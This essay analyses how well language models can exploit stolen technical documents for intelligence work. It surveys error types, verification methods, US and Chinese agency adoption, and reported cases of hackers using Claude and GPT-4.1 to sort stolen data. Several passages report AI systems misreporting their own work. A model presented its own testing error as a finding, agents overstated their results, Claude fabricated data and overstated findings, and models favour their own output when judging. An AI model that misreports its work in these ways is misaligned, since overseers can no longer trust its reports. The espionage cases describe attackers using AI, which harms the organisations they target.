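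There is much less public evidence on engineering drawings, where a small symbol can specify how far a part may deviate from its intended shape. Broader tests of engineering work suggest caution. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced difficult tasks in fields that include chip design, hardware design and materials science, and the best model scored 12 per cent. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead on the benchmark's 206 tasks by late November. A low score on these tasks is evidence that a model would struggle to finish a design from incomplete documents. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot read a drawing, since many engineers who can read one could not have designed the part.

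Code is the easiest material to analyse reliably, because a model can run it and see what happens. Hong and colleagues also found that models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. But a model can run a program and still misunderstand the result. In one of Hong and colleagues' experiments, GPT-6 Astra was asked to test other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

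### What the errors look like

Omission is probably the most dangerous error when analysing an archive, because nothing in the finished report reveals it. An engineer can check a suspicious claim, but has no reason to look for a document the model never mentioned. Missing conditions are equally hard to notice, for example when a report says that an alloy survived 1,100 degrees but leaves out that it did so for only ten minutes.

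Language models now produce fewer fabrications, which are statements that the documents do not support. Queen and Zou cite a 2023 experiment in which 55 per cent of the references that ChatGPT gave were fake. When they sent the same requests to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented references. False statements about niche subjects have become less frequent but still occur, and a company's unpublished blade research is extremely niche. Fabrications have also appeared in a real espionage campaign.

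A model may also mistake a superseded version of a document for the final one. Suppose a March draft gives the casting temperature as 1,480 degrees and the June report corrects it to 1,520. A search may return only the draft, in which case the model cannot account for the correction. Even with both documents, the model may combine details from each into a process that nobody ever used.

A related problem is that models learn outdated information in training, and newer information does not always displace it. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on medical questions, including 512 whose accepted answer had changed over time, and found that all eight had memorised some outdated answers. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of a small open-weight model confidently repeating a scientific claim despite later corrections. A model given the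 current document should do better, though the results on contradicted facts suggest that weaker models may still fall back on what they learned in training.

Research archives are full of proposals, schedules and targets, and a model may report a plan as a result. Under the heading "Objectives", a proposal might state that "the coated blade completes 500 hours without cracking" because that is the target for next year's test. If a summary leaves out the heading, the sentence becomes a false report of success. The mistake is easy to make when a project failed, because the proposal may run to forty pages while the only record of the failure is a two-line message.

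Models can be overconfident about their own results as well. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the agents had not seen. The agents achieved at most 15 per cent of the paper's improvement. Owen and Bye conclude that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim otherwise.

### A sceptical case from counterterrorism

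One sceptical argument, made in August 2025, is that language models have limited use in counterterrorism and can do harm there. It starts from the fact that they produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, so a familiar pattern can outweigh the words they were given. For example, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" is famous for containing every letter of the alphabet. When "dog" was replaced with "cat", Google's AI search tool still described the sentence as containing every letter, although it no longer had a *d* or *g*.

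The claim that models confidently invent things is out of date, at least for the leading ones. Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, after using Claude Fable 5.2, that its weak points were no longer simple errors or hallucinations. The fox example still describes a weakness, because the tests with contradicted facts caused the same kind of mistake. The better models mostly avoided it in their answers, but were less successful when citing their evidence.

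The second objection is that an analyst cannot easily judge how certain a model is. Current models will state a level of confidence if asked, but it is not very informative about any single claim. Lenz Research compared several models' verdicts on factual claims and found that stated confidence was informative only in aggregate. The models agreed much more often on claims when all of them were confident. An analyst could use this to decide which claims to check first, but not to conclude that a particular claim has a 90 per cent chance of being true.

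Sceptics also warn that sophisticated analysis of messy data can create false certainty. This is true when data is missing, since no model can recover test records that the thief failed to copy. The warning is less persuasive when data is merely disorganised, because even these sceptics accept that AI can help turn raw information into structured records, which is a large part of analysing a technical archive.

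The strongest surviving objection is that people who use the models may rely on them too much. In an experiment cited in support, people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity than those who wrote without it, and increasingly copied and pasted. The legal study is closer to document analysis. Its organisers showed the expert the model's reasoning on 151 documents, and he changed ten judgements to "relevant" and six to "borderline". Cameron points out that nobody knows whether these changes corrected mistakes or the expert was merely persuaded, because no second expert checked them. The organisers also did not test whether the model's reasoning could lead the expert to abandon correct judgements.

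The danger is smaller with a technical archive than in counterterrorism, because a mistake that persuades an analyst may still fail in the laboratory.

### Checking without the author

A thief who doubts a report normally cannot ask the person who wrote it, as a colleague could, and has to rely on the documents and on experiments.

The simplest check is to make the model cite the passage behind each claim. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the file, and an engineer can read one paragraph instead of forty pages. Requiring citations can also improve the answers. In tests by Banerjee and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 percentage points on texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, though it did not help every model.

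A genuine quotation can still be misleading. Cameron reports Maura Grossman's point that a citation shows the model used the right document, but not that it interpreted the document correctly. The engineer therefore has to read enough of the surrounding text to learn whether the passage is a plan, a draft or a final result. Reading the passage before the model's explanation would also reduce the risk of being persuaded by a wrong explanation. Neither check protects against a document that its owner has deliberately falsified.

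Repeating the analysis can expose unstable answers. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports a test in which models extracted the structure of a set of instructions several times. The overlap between the repeated answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, even though the structure was marked and the models only had to copy it. If a second run gives a different casting temperature, an engineer knows to check the source.

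Runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between independent runs would be. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions, and each run missed about 17 per cent of the 316 relevant papers. If the misses had been independent, only about nine papers (0.17 × 0.17 × 316) would have been missed by both runs, and combining the runs would have raised recall from 83 to 97 per cent. Both runs missed 40 of the same papers, so combining them raised recall only to 87 per cent.

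The second run recovered 15 of the 55 papers that the first had missed, or 27 per cent. If a second run recovered the same share of missed documents in the example of the five key documents, recall would rise from 90 to about 93 per cent, and the chance of finding all five from 59 to 68 per cent. If the two runs' misses were independent, that chance would be 95 per cent. Using a different model or a human reader for the second run may help more. In the gaze study, which compared two human and seven AI screenings, seven relevant papers were each found by only one screening, and it was always a human one.

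A second model can grade the first one's conclusions, but it is a poor substitute for an expert. Evans found that automated graders agreed only weakly with scientists, and that giving the graders other documents barely helped. Models also tend to prefer their own work when judging, and according to Queen and Zou, this tendency has become stronger since researchers first reported it. Hong found models that preferred their own output to better human work.

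Analysts can look for omissions by reading a random sample of the documents the model rejected. The sample has to cover every stage of the review. In the legal study, the human team's own check suggested that the review had found all the relevant documents, while the random sample of the whole collection suggested it had found 64 per cent. The team's check could not detect documents that reviewers had wrongly marked as irrelevant, and the software had learned from those mistakes.

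Sampling works poorly when only a handful of documents matter. If analysts read 1,000 rejected documents and find nothing useful, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the rejected documents are useful. In an archive of 100,000 documents, almost 300 useful ones could still be among those rejected. If only five documents explain how to cast a blade, the analysts could easily miss all of them.

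Testing the content itself can resolve more questions. If the archive includes a program and its recorded results, an agent can run the program and compare the numbers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents wrote and reviewed one another's studies over twelve weeks. They kept a record linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that produced them, and they checked work reliably when they could run the code. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents still needed people to guide the research.

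Checking the analysis by running a stolen program depends on having the right files. The program may need a missing data set or a particular version of other software, and without them it may fail to run or give a different result even if the analysis is correct. Even a matching result confirms only that the program produces the recorded numbers, which could still come from a badly designed experiment.

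For a physical design, engineers can first check whether the documents agree. If a report gives the force on a blade and a drawing gives its cross-section, the force divided by the cross-sectional area should roughly equal the average stress in the test log. A large discrepancy may mean the model has matched the report to the wrong drawing. A computer simulation can then rule out designs that would bend or overheat. But the simulation needs accurate data on the alloy, and if the model misread the report containing those data, the blade may pass the simulation and still crack in the test rig.

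## What have intelligence agencies adopted?

Most of what intelligence agencies have disclosed about their language models concerns news, social media and other material that anyone can read or buy. Even if thousands of an agency's analysts used a model every day, that would not show that any of them used it on stolen technical documents. Officials also tend to describe purchases, trials and plans in the same speech as tools already in use.

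### The American centre for captured files

In 2001 the United States set up the National Media Exploitation Center to coordinate how the FBI, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and others analysed the documents, photographs and video that American forces collected in Afghanistan and other war zones. This work fell under the official definition of document and media exploitation, which excludes publicly available material.

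Procurement notices listed by Intelligence Community News give some idea of what the agencies were buying before language models. In April 2014 a contracting office that buys for the DIA sought outside help with document exploitation. In February 2016 the same office sought small businesses for "file associative link analysis", presumably a way of connecting related files. The agencies' research arm, IARPA, was working on translation. It described its MATERIAL programme as using machine learning to turn foreign text and speech into usable intelligence, including in less widely spoken languages such as Kazakh, Swahili and Pashto (IARPA, 2021).

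In November 2021 the DIA's chief of staff, John Kirchhofer, announced that the centre would shrink and shift its focus to competition with China. C4ISRNET's *US military’s National Media Exploitation Center to refocus on China* reported that Kirchhofer expected more openings for Mandarin speakers and fewer for speakers of Arabic, Urdu and Pashto. A language model that already handles both Pashto and Chinese can switch between them at once, whereas a Pashto linguist would need years of training to read a Chinese radar manual.

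The DIA has since merged the centre with its office for open-source intelligence, which comes from public or commercially available material. In Federal News Network's *DIA consolidates open source, media exploitation organizations* (2026), Scott Kirkpatrick, the agency's director for science and technology, said that both organisations depended heavily on data but had not been investing in AI together. He said the new National Digital Exploitation and Open Source Center was doing "a lot more in-depth analysis" of collected material, but he credited the integration of the two teams, so the remark is poor evidence of what AI contributed. The merger also came during staff cuts, which gave the agency another reason to combine offices.

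One American tool applies language models to captured files. Riverside Research's *Augmenting Foreign Materiel Exploitation*, an undated product sheet, describes software called Forest that translates, summarises and tags documents found on recovered devices. Riverside Research built it for an Air Force squadron that takes foreign equipment apart to learn how it works. The squadron had asked for better ways to triage data. A companion program, Pandora, connects the data from the squadron's reverse-engineering programs and makes them searchable, with language models to be added later. The sheet describes rapid prototyping, so it shows that the squadron wanted such a tool, but not that anyone there relies on it.

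### What the analysts use

The CIA developed Osiris, the first language model known to be in wide use in American intelligence. By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 intelligence agencies were using it, according to *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024). Osiris writes annotated summaries of open-source material, and analysts can question it through a chatbot. It combines several commercial models, which the CIA's chief technology officer at the time, Nand Mulchandani, declined to name.

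The same month, Microsoft began offering OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks, though the government still had to accredit it as secure enough for classified work. Mulchandani would not tell Bajak whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on its classified networks.

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* adds that the projects included data processing and language translation, both steps in exploiting a document.

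Defense One wrote only that the CIA had used AI to generate the report, while Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as the work of AI alone. Defense One did not mention the report's subject or whether it drew on secret sources. A single report shows that the agency was willing to try this, but not that the practice had become routine.

The coworkers were still only planned. Ellis said they would help analysts draft key judgements, edit for clarity and check drafts against the agency's standards, and would also triage material and flag trends. Analysts do the first three tasks after they have understood the evidence, and only triage would help with a backlog of unread files. Semafor reports a two-year deadline for building the coworkers into all of the CIA's analysis platforms. Ellis expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within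 a decade.

By June 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, was referring to the agency's "widespread adoption of AI". In the same speech (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026), he announced a "data sprint" to standardise data across the agency and make it easier to find and exploit. If the CIA still had to standardise its data, its analysts probably could not yet use a model to search everything the agency had collected.

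The other agencies are also reorganising. President Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 told them to buy AI faster and work more with companies, according to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, planned a new AI centre as part of a restructuring that should be fully in operation in January 2027. It had already finished a "roadmap" covering generative AI by September 2023. In a records request, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) complained that the NSA and the Pentagon had not released even a declassified version of the report on an earlier joint evaluation of the NSA's AI.

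In 2025, the DIA's Task Force SABRE began building AI tools for the whole agency. Kirkpatrick said the task force was becoming a permanent hub that would find successful projects in individual offices and spread them. *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions* (Edwards, July 2026) reported that the agency had expanded its AI and open-source intelligence work to help analysts handle growing volumes of data.

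| System | Material | What officials or developers disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Osiris (CIA, shared with other agencies) | Public and commercial data | Thousands of users by May 2024 |
| GPT-4 for top-secret networks (Microsoft) | Classified | On offer in May 2024, awaiting accreditation |
| Forest (Air Force squadron) | Files from recovered devices | Prototype, undated |
| AI-generated report (CIA) | Undisclosed | First one produced in 2025 |
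| AI coworkers (CIA) | Analysts' drafts and incoming material | Announced in April 2026 |
| AI mission centre (NSA) | Undisclosed | Full operation due in January 2027 |

Osiris is the only system here with a known number of users, but it works on open sources, so it falls outside the official definition of document exploitation. Agencies have good reasons not to disclose their classified tools, so the models they use on secret files may be more advanced than the table suggests. According to Semafor, both the CIA and MI6 were using AI by 2024.

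### What the Chinese army has bought and patented

In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) examined patents, procurement records, research articles and contractors' advertising to find out how China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses generative AI for intelligence. She concluded that the PLA had designed such systems and had probably bought some. She did not test the documents' technical claims, and warned that developers and sellers have an incentive to exaggerate.

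The most ambitious design comes from a research academy within Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms manufacturer. The academy's patent application of October 2024, granted in May 2025, proposes adapting ChatGLM, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. The inventors would collect material from open sources, spies, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical intelligence. They would turn it into nine data sets and use those to make two more. One is a searchable store of embeddings, kept up to date so that the model can draw on recent intelligence. The other is a set of example tasks, checked by military specialists, for further training.

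For technical intelligence, the patent proposes a library of weapons and equipment with their performance figures, and a method for finding connections between weapons, such as a shared technical origin. An engineer could use the library to compare a stolen test result with everything else known about an engine. But a patent application does not require a working product. The academy also claims that its model could support every stage of intelligence work, from planning to evaluation, which is much broader than any result Haver found.

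The PLA's own institutes filed five narrower patent applications in 2024. The Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, wanted to turn English-language websites into news briefs in Chinese, summarise open-source material cheaply and build data sets of political and economic events. The National University of Defense Technology proposed using language models to process satellite imagery and to extract events from text. The applications mention many foreign models, including Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, as well as Chinese ones such as Alibaba's Qwen. The inventors did not necessarily use all of them. One application has OpenAI's logo in its diagrams, but Haver could not tell whether its inventors had used any of the company's tools.

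Procurement records are better evidence of demand, because the buyer intends to pay. Haver found hundreds of probable references to generative AI in the procurement records of the PLA and the Chinese defence industry, but only three were likely for intelligence, and another 15 plausibly were. One of the three was for collecting and analysing internet data, and another was for spotting early signs of infectious disease online.

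The third example is the closest to analysing technical archives. In August 2024 a research institute of the state shipbuilding company invited bids for software to prepare documents for science and technology intelligence. The software had to process PDF, Word, PowerPoint, Excel and web files, extract pictures and tables automatically, and filter out sensitive content. Part of it was to use an OpenAI interface to score a model's answers, although the US government had restricted exports to the institute in 2020. The tender does not show where the documents came from, and Haver notes that the institute has a record of open-source work, but the software could also process stolen files in those formats.

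The institute asked for software that could process at least 1,000 characters a second. The archive described earlier, with 100,000 documents and a billion words, would have about six billion characters in English. At the minimum speed, one copy of the software would take about 70 days to process it, and ten copies would take about a week.

The PLA took up new Chinese models quickly. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and the first military procurement document to mention the company appeared in February. By late May Haver had counted more than 150 references, including duplicates. These records do not show whether the models were for intelligence or ordinary office work, which is also unclear for the CIA's 300 projects.

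One contractor, the Chinese data company TRS, claims an intelligence use. It based its own model on a DeepSeek model and derived a version for open-source intelligence. It lists "multiple defense departments" and two military universities among the customers. TRS reported about $3.4 million in revenue from its open-source intelligence business in 2024 and 90 new defence customers that year, so the average customer paid less than $38,000. That would pay for access to a service or a small trial, but is unlikely to cover a system built around a ministry's secret files.

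A competitor, DataExa, advertises a "Tianji military large model" with more than 70 uses, including intelligence analysis. A November 2023 promotional video from the company shows an analyst's chatbot running on ChatGLM. Its development platform also included Llama and BLOOM, an open model from an international research project. Publicly available foreign models therefore helped Chinese contractors get started before DeepSeek's models became popular, and the foreign developers could not withdraw the files afterwards.

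### Doubts among Chinese experts

In November 2023, staff at the information research centre of the PLA's Academy of Military Science published an article on generative AI in defence science and technology intelligence, the field that would handle stolen technical documents. They thought a model could introduce analysts to unfamiliar technical subjects, find relationships in large amounts of data and check their conclusions for bias. They expected it to assist analysts and did not argue that it could replace them.

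The researchers also saw obstacles. No model had been designed for their field, and there was too little text to train one, partly because state secrets and sensitive intelligence are difficult to use for training. Models handled uncertain or biased information poorly, and their answers were hard to explain. A technological rival could use AI to produce fake technical documents. The researchers recommended introducing the technology gradually, measuring whether it helped, combining human and machine work, and developing ways to trace a model's statements to their sources.

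In June 2024 other researchers, some from the same centre, described a model for open-source intelligence that they had built from Llama. They claimed it could support intelligence analysis and command decisions, but wrote in the same article that current language models fabricated too much to be used directly in open-source intelligence.

Some of these objections have weakened as models have improved. Leading models now fabricate much less, and the lack of a specialist model matters less when a general one has some knowledge of metallurgy. Training on secrets is still difficult because of the rules for handling them.

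Researchers at a Chinese police university warned in 2024 that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. Haver worries instead that models trained to follow Communist Party ideology will make analysis less objective. Either bias could distort a judgement about a foreign government's intentions. It should do much less harm to an analysis of casting temperatures, although an ideologically cautious model might understate a failure in a prestigious state project.

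Haver could not predict how far the PLA would integrate generative AI into its intelligence work or how well the technology would perform. In her view, both depend on the results of the PLA's experiments and on whether it judges those results accurately. If the PLA misreads a failed trial, it could end up with faster but less accurate intelligence.

### Few measured results

The clearest published result comes from Sable Spear, an American operation in 2019 against the Chinese trade in fentanyl, a powerful opioid. According to Bajak, a contractor called Rhombus Power used AI to search unclassified data, mostly from the internet and the dark web, and found twice as many companies and five times as many people in illegal or suspicious trade as human analysts did working alone. Rhombus also used an early form of generative AI to summarise the evidence for possible criminal cases.

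American intelligence officials publicised these figures, and the DIA's Brian Drake, who coordinated the project, said the work would have been impossible without AI. Neither Drake nor the contractor was a neutral judge. The comparison also measures only how much the system found. Some of the additional people may have been innocent, and without knowing how many, we cannot calculate the system's precision. Bajak reports that the summaries saved "countless work hours", but gives no number.

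Recent official statements are no more precise. Ratcliffe's speech gives figures for purchasing but none for documents read or hours saved. Federal News Network's report quotes Kirkpatrick's claim of "great dividends" from the DIA's merger but gives no numbers. An agency could test a model's effect by giving two teams the same batch of captured files, letting only one team use the model, and comparing what they found and how long they took. Some agency may well have done this in secret.

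One of the few public figures for a growing backlog concerns the State Department, which is not an intelligence agency. The American Historical Association puts the department's annual review of old diplomatic cables at more than 100,000, and expects the number to exceed 650,000 by 2030. Without more staff, each reviewer would have to handle about six and a half times as many. Cables are well suited to machine learning because their format has changed little and reviewers' past decisions can serve as training data. Files that an intelligence service has recently copied from a network lack these advantages.

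### Buying and approving the software

Before Ratcliffe took over in 2025, buying a new technology for the whole CIA took as long as 24 months on average, and a security assessment added at least nine more. If the agency had started to buy GPT-4 in May 2024, when Microsoft offered it for top-secret networks, a 33-month process would have ended in February 2027, when the model would have been several generations old.

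The CIA now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months, and Ratcliffe said it had made nearly 400 in half a year. That figure covers all kinds of technology. He did not say in the speech how long security assessments now take, so the agency may be buying software faster than it can approve the software for secret work.

Analysts can also lose a tool they already use because of a political dispute. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary then declared its products a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out. Anthropic challenged this in court. Ellis, without naming the company, said in April that the CIA would diversify its suppliers so that no single one could constrain it. Diversifying adds work, because each additional model needs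 its own security assessment and tests of how often it misses a document.

### Secrets that cannot share an archive

Even an approved model may not be allowed to search everything its owner has collected. Agencies divide secrets into compartments, and officers may see only the compartments they need for their work. Suppose three of the five documents on casting the turbine blade came from a hacked network, and the other two are in a separate compartment to protect the identity of the human source who supplied them. An engineer with access only to the hacked documents would receive three of the five, even if the search found every relevant document it was allowed to see.

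Retrieval systems can enforce these limits, because software can check a reader's clearance before it sends any passage to the model. The limits are much harder to enforce when an agency trains a model on the documents. John Beieler, who led AI work at the office that oversees the American agencies, told Bajak in 2024 that nobody could reliably remove one piece of information from a model. A model trained on all five documents might reveal a detail from the protected source to anyone who asked the right question. The PLA researchers' difficulty with training on state secrets probably has a similar cause.

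If a model summarises documents from four compartments together, the summary may be too sensitive for anyone without access to all four, and each further layer of summaries could have fewer permitted readers. Analysts could avoid this by summarising each compartment separately, but then the model could not make connections between them.

The CIA has faced a version of this restriction for years. Before generative AI, its software alerted analysts outside working hours when something important happened. The alerts could not include what had happened, because that was classified, so analysts had to come in to find out.

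Keeping files apart also limits the damage from a theft. In November 2026 hackers breached an unclassified intelligence system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*). A person familiar with the incident said it did not affect classified systems. If an agency pooled its secret files for a model to search, both its own analysts and anyone who broke in could exploit them more easily.

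### Standards of proof

Mulchandani said in 2024 that intelligence analysts must be able to show where their information comes from "with absolute certainty". He compared generative models to a "crazy, drunk friend" who can be insightful but also makes things up. Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the CIA, doubted that any president would accept a conclusion only because a black box had produced it.

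This requirement is easier to meet in document exploitation than in forecasting, because a model can cite the page that gives a casting temperature but can't cite one that confirms a prediction that one country will invade another. The DIA puts its AI systems through a quality assurance framework. Kirkpatrick said the framework checks that the systems are explainable and meet the agency's standards of analysis, and that the process helps staff overcome their hesitation about using AI.

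*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's in-house journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that analysts may give AI-written assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and may spread the error when they share their work. Citations then offer little protection, because if three analysts repeat a model's mistaken reading of one test report, a fourth may count them as three independent sources. An audit would have to record which model each analyst used, on which documents, and what the analyst changed.

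Former officials disagree about whether these difficulties justify waiting. In *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the former defence intelligence officer Zachery Tyson Brown called the drive to put generative AI into the most sensitive systems "irresponsible, at best", because the applications were brittle and untested. In a more recent article, *Software-Defined Intelligence*, the former senior CIA analyst Schlickenmaier argues that the agencies risk becoming obsolete if they do not change. The case for waiting is weaker for technical archives than for most intelligence work, because engineers can test a model's answers.

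The risk of machine translation also depends on the setting. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026) argues that armies will still need human linguists, who are often the first to hear life-or-death intelligence and can judge the mood of a local population. A linguist listening to enemy radio may have seconds to get a sentence right, whereas an analyst can return to a stolen report and have a second model translate it or ask a human about a doubtful paragraph.

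### Cheaper collection and more noise

If these barriers fall, agencies will be able to process more files, but AI may also change the material they collect. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the March issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, Thomas Mulligan (2026) argues that AI will make technical collection cheap and widely available but flood it with noise and disinformation. Mulligan, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, served as a CIA case officer, someone who recruits and handles spies. He writes that the article is about what intelligence officers ought to do and makes few claims about what they do now.

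He points out that satellite images once gave an advantage to the few countries that could launch satellites, but now anyone can download or order them. If AI makes other kinds of technical collection as widely available, he argues, a service will gain less from being good at them because its rivals will be good at them too. The advantage will then come from secrets that only a human source can reach, such as a leader's intentions or files on a computer with no network connection.

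Mulligan's second argument is about disinformation. He imagines a country where some phone calls each day have intelligence value and the security service generates ten times as many convincing fakes. Only one in 11 of the calls that seem valuable would then be genuine. Someone who intercepts them learns what each speaker said but not which speakers were real, while a human source might know that a particular call took place.

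Spies can use the same technology to cheat their handlers. An agent could give a privately run model the names of colleagues, an organisation chart and past reports, and ask it to invent plausible secrets to sell. Mulligan writes that until recently, fabricators found it hard to produce convincing documents without an intelligence agency's help. That difficulty has largely gone, so a single document from an unproven source is now less trustworthy. A complete copy of a company's network is harder to fake, because thousands of emails, drawings and test logs would have to be consistent.

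Mulligan also points out that case officers will pass on anything about terrorism or the Chinese military without being asked, but may not recognise the value of a remark about extreme ultraviolet lithography, a method of making advanced chips. He recommends giving all case officers basic training in AI and regularly updated lists of what analysts want to know. The Stasi had less need of such measures because many of its technical informants were engineers.

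Mulligan concludes that human spies will matter more, as might be expected of a former case officer. Part of the argument depends on how good AI becomes at detecting fakes, which Mulligan leaves open. The argument is most convincing where fakes are easy to make and slow to check. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 documents a month and receives ten fakes for every genuine report. If it can't tell them apart before testing, it will test only four or five genuine reports a month. A source inside the company who knows which reports its engineers rely on could spare the laboratory most of the other tests.

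## Have hackers used language models on stolen data?

In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that AI would let hackers analyse stolen data faster and use it to train models. By May 2025 it judged that hackers were "almost certainly already using AI" to process the data they stole. Investigators have since documented several cases. In most, the hackers wanted passwords, personal records or material for extortion, but two groups with links to governments used a model while working on technology companies' files.

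### Sorting a technology company's data

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group broke into a handful of them and used Anthropic's model Claude for 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work.

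The hackers told Claude to search one technology company's databases, pick out proprietary information and sort it by its value as intelligence. A person reviewed the results only at the end, when deciding what to copy out of the network. The group could therefore do some of its triage before the theft was complete, whereas Soviet collectors had to bring documents home before specialists could evaluate them.

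Anthropic also gave an example of a database extraction in which Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. Only the last three of Claude's nine tasks were analysis: finding anything of intelligence value, sorting it by sensitivity and usefulness, and writing a summary. The timings are good evidence of how little supervision the model needed, but a poor guide to how long it would take to understand an engineering report, because the data were user account details, which are much simpler.

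At 250 words a minute, a person can read 5,000 words in 20 minutes, so the reviewer could have read Claude's summary but very little of the data behind it. This was risky, because Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. Hackers can test a password in seconds, but they often won't know a technical field well enough to notice that a supposed trade secret is already in a textbook.

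Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though probably a smaller one now that models have improved since 2025. The group also had Claude keep notes on everything it found, and the group seems to have handed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted. Anthropic did not report what happened to the data after that.

### A drone's vision system

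The public case closest to exploiting a technical archive involves GTG-20006, a group that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) connects to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard. The report covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and showed a recurring interest in military drones. It copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the complete software development kit for a drone vision system, which lets a drone interpret what its camera records. A development kit is the code and documentation that programmers need to build on a product.

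The hackers used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. At the pages-per-gigabyte rate The Washington Times used for the Iranian thefts, even 200 gigabytes would be about 9.5 million pages, or nearly two months' work for the 1,000 people at the Qatar centre. The number of distinct pages was probably much smaller, because emails repeat text and attachments from other emails. Anthropic did not specify whether "organise" meant putting files in folders, reading them, or something in between.

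The group then spent several days reverse-engineering the vision system, that is, working out how its makers had designed it. They recovered its architecture (how the parts fit together), a list of its hardware components, the suppliers it depended on and details of an unannounced product. They seemed particularly interested in the built-in software for controlling military drones and processing their images.

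A drone manufacturer could use this information to copy the architecture and try to buy the same components. An intelligence service could choose its next targets from the list of suppliers, and an army could prepare for the unannounced product. The result is much closer to a finished intelligence report than the sorted database in the Chinese case was.

A development kit is also unusually easy to exploit. A company writes it for outside programmers, so it includes explanations that an internal test report does not. Much of it is code, which an analyst can run. If a product consists largely of components that anyone can buy, a list of them gives a rival much of what it needs to copy the product. Such a list would help far less with a single-crystal turbine blade, which is one part that the rival would still have to learn to cast.

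It is also unclear how much of the reverse-engineering Claude did. Anthropic wrote that the group used AI at every point in its operations, but listed only extraction and organisation as uses for stolen data. Anthropic did not estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. There is no public evidence that this work has improved any Russian drone.

Language models at the time may have been capable of more than this case shows. The group used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no sign that it had used the more capable Fable or Mythos models.

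### What the victim would pay to protect

Extortionists need to know which data matters most, which is an easier question than spies have to answer. In late June 2026, a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to help break into six organisations. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports that the operator asked Claude which of one company's databases mattered most. Claude ranked them and pointed to the live production database and the store of client documents.

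A model can judge which systems a victim most needs from the victim's network alone, because a company usually depends most on the systems it uses every day. Judging what a spy would value also requires knowing what engineers elsewhere can already build, so a model that ranks databases well for a blackmailer may rank them badly for a rival manufacturer. The turbine blade report might save the rival years of research, even though its owner would hardly notice if someone deleted one of the copies.

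Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes criminals using AI in similar ways. They summarise and categorise stolen files, look for the most sensitive ones and use the results to set the ransom. Some also have a model identify the most valuable data before they move it, so that they have less to transfer. Microsoft found that people still chose the targets and objectives. Its account is evidence that criminals analyse stolen data with AI, but Microsoft did not count how often they do.

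Many extortionists need very little analysis, because a threat to publish files can work even if the person making it has not read them. One Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's 2026 report stole about 26 gigabytes from a single victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, through either a ransom or a sale.

In a large breach in Mexico, a hacker used a language model to analyse stolen data, mainly to support the intrusion. The hacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, according to the security company Gambit Security. SC Media reports that GPT-4.1 analysed data from 305 internal servers and wrote detailed reports on how the servers were set up. Such reports help a hacker navigate a network, but they do not provide the knowledge contained in its documents.

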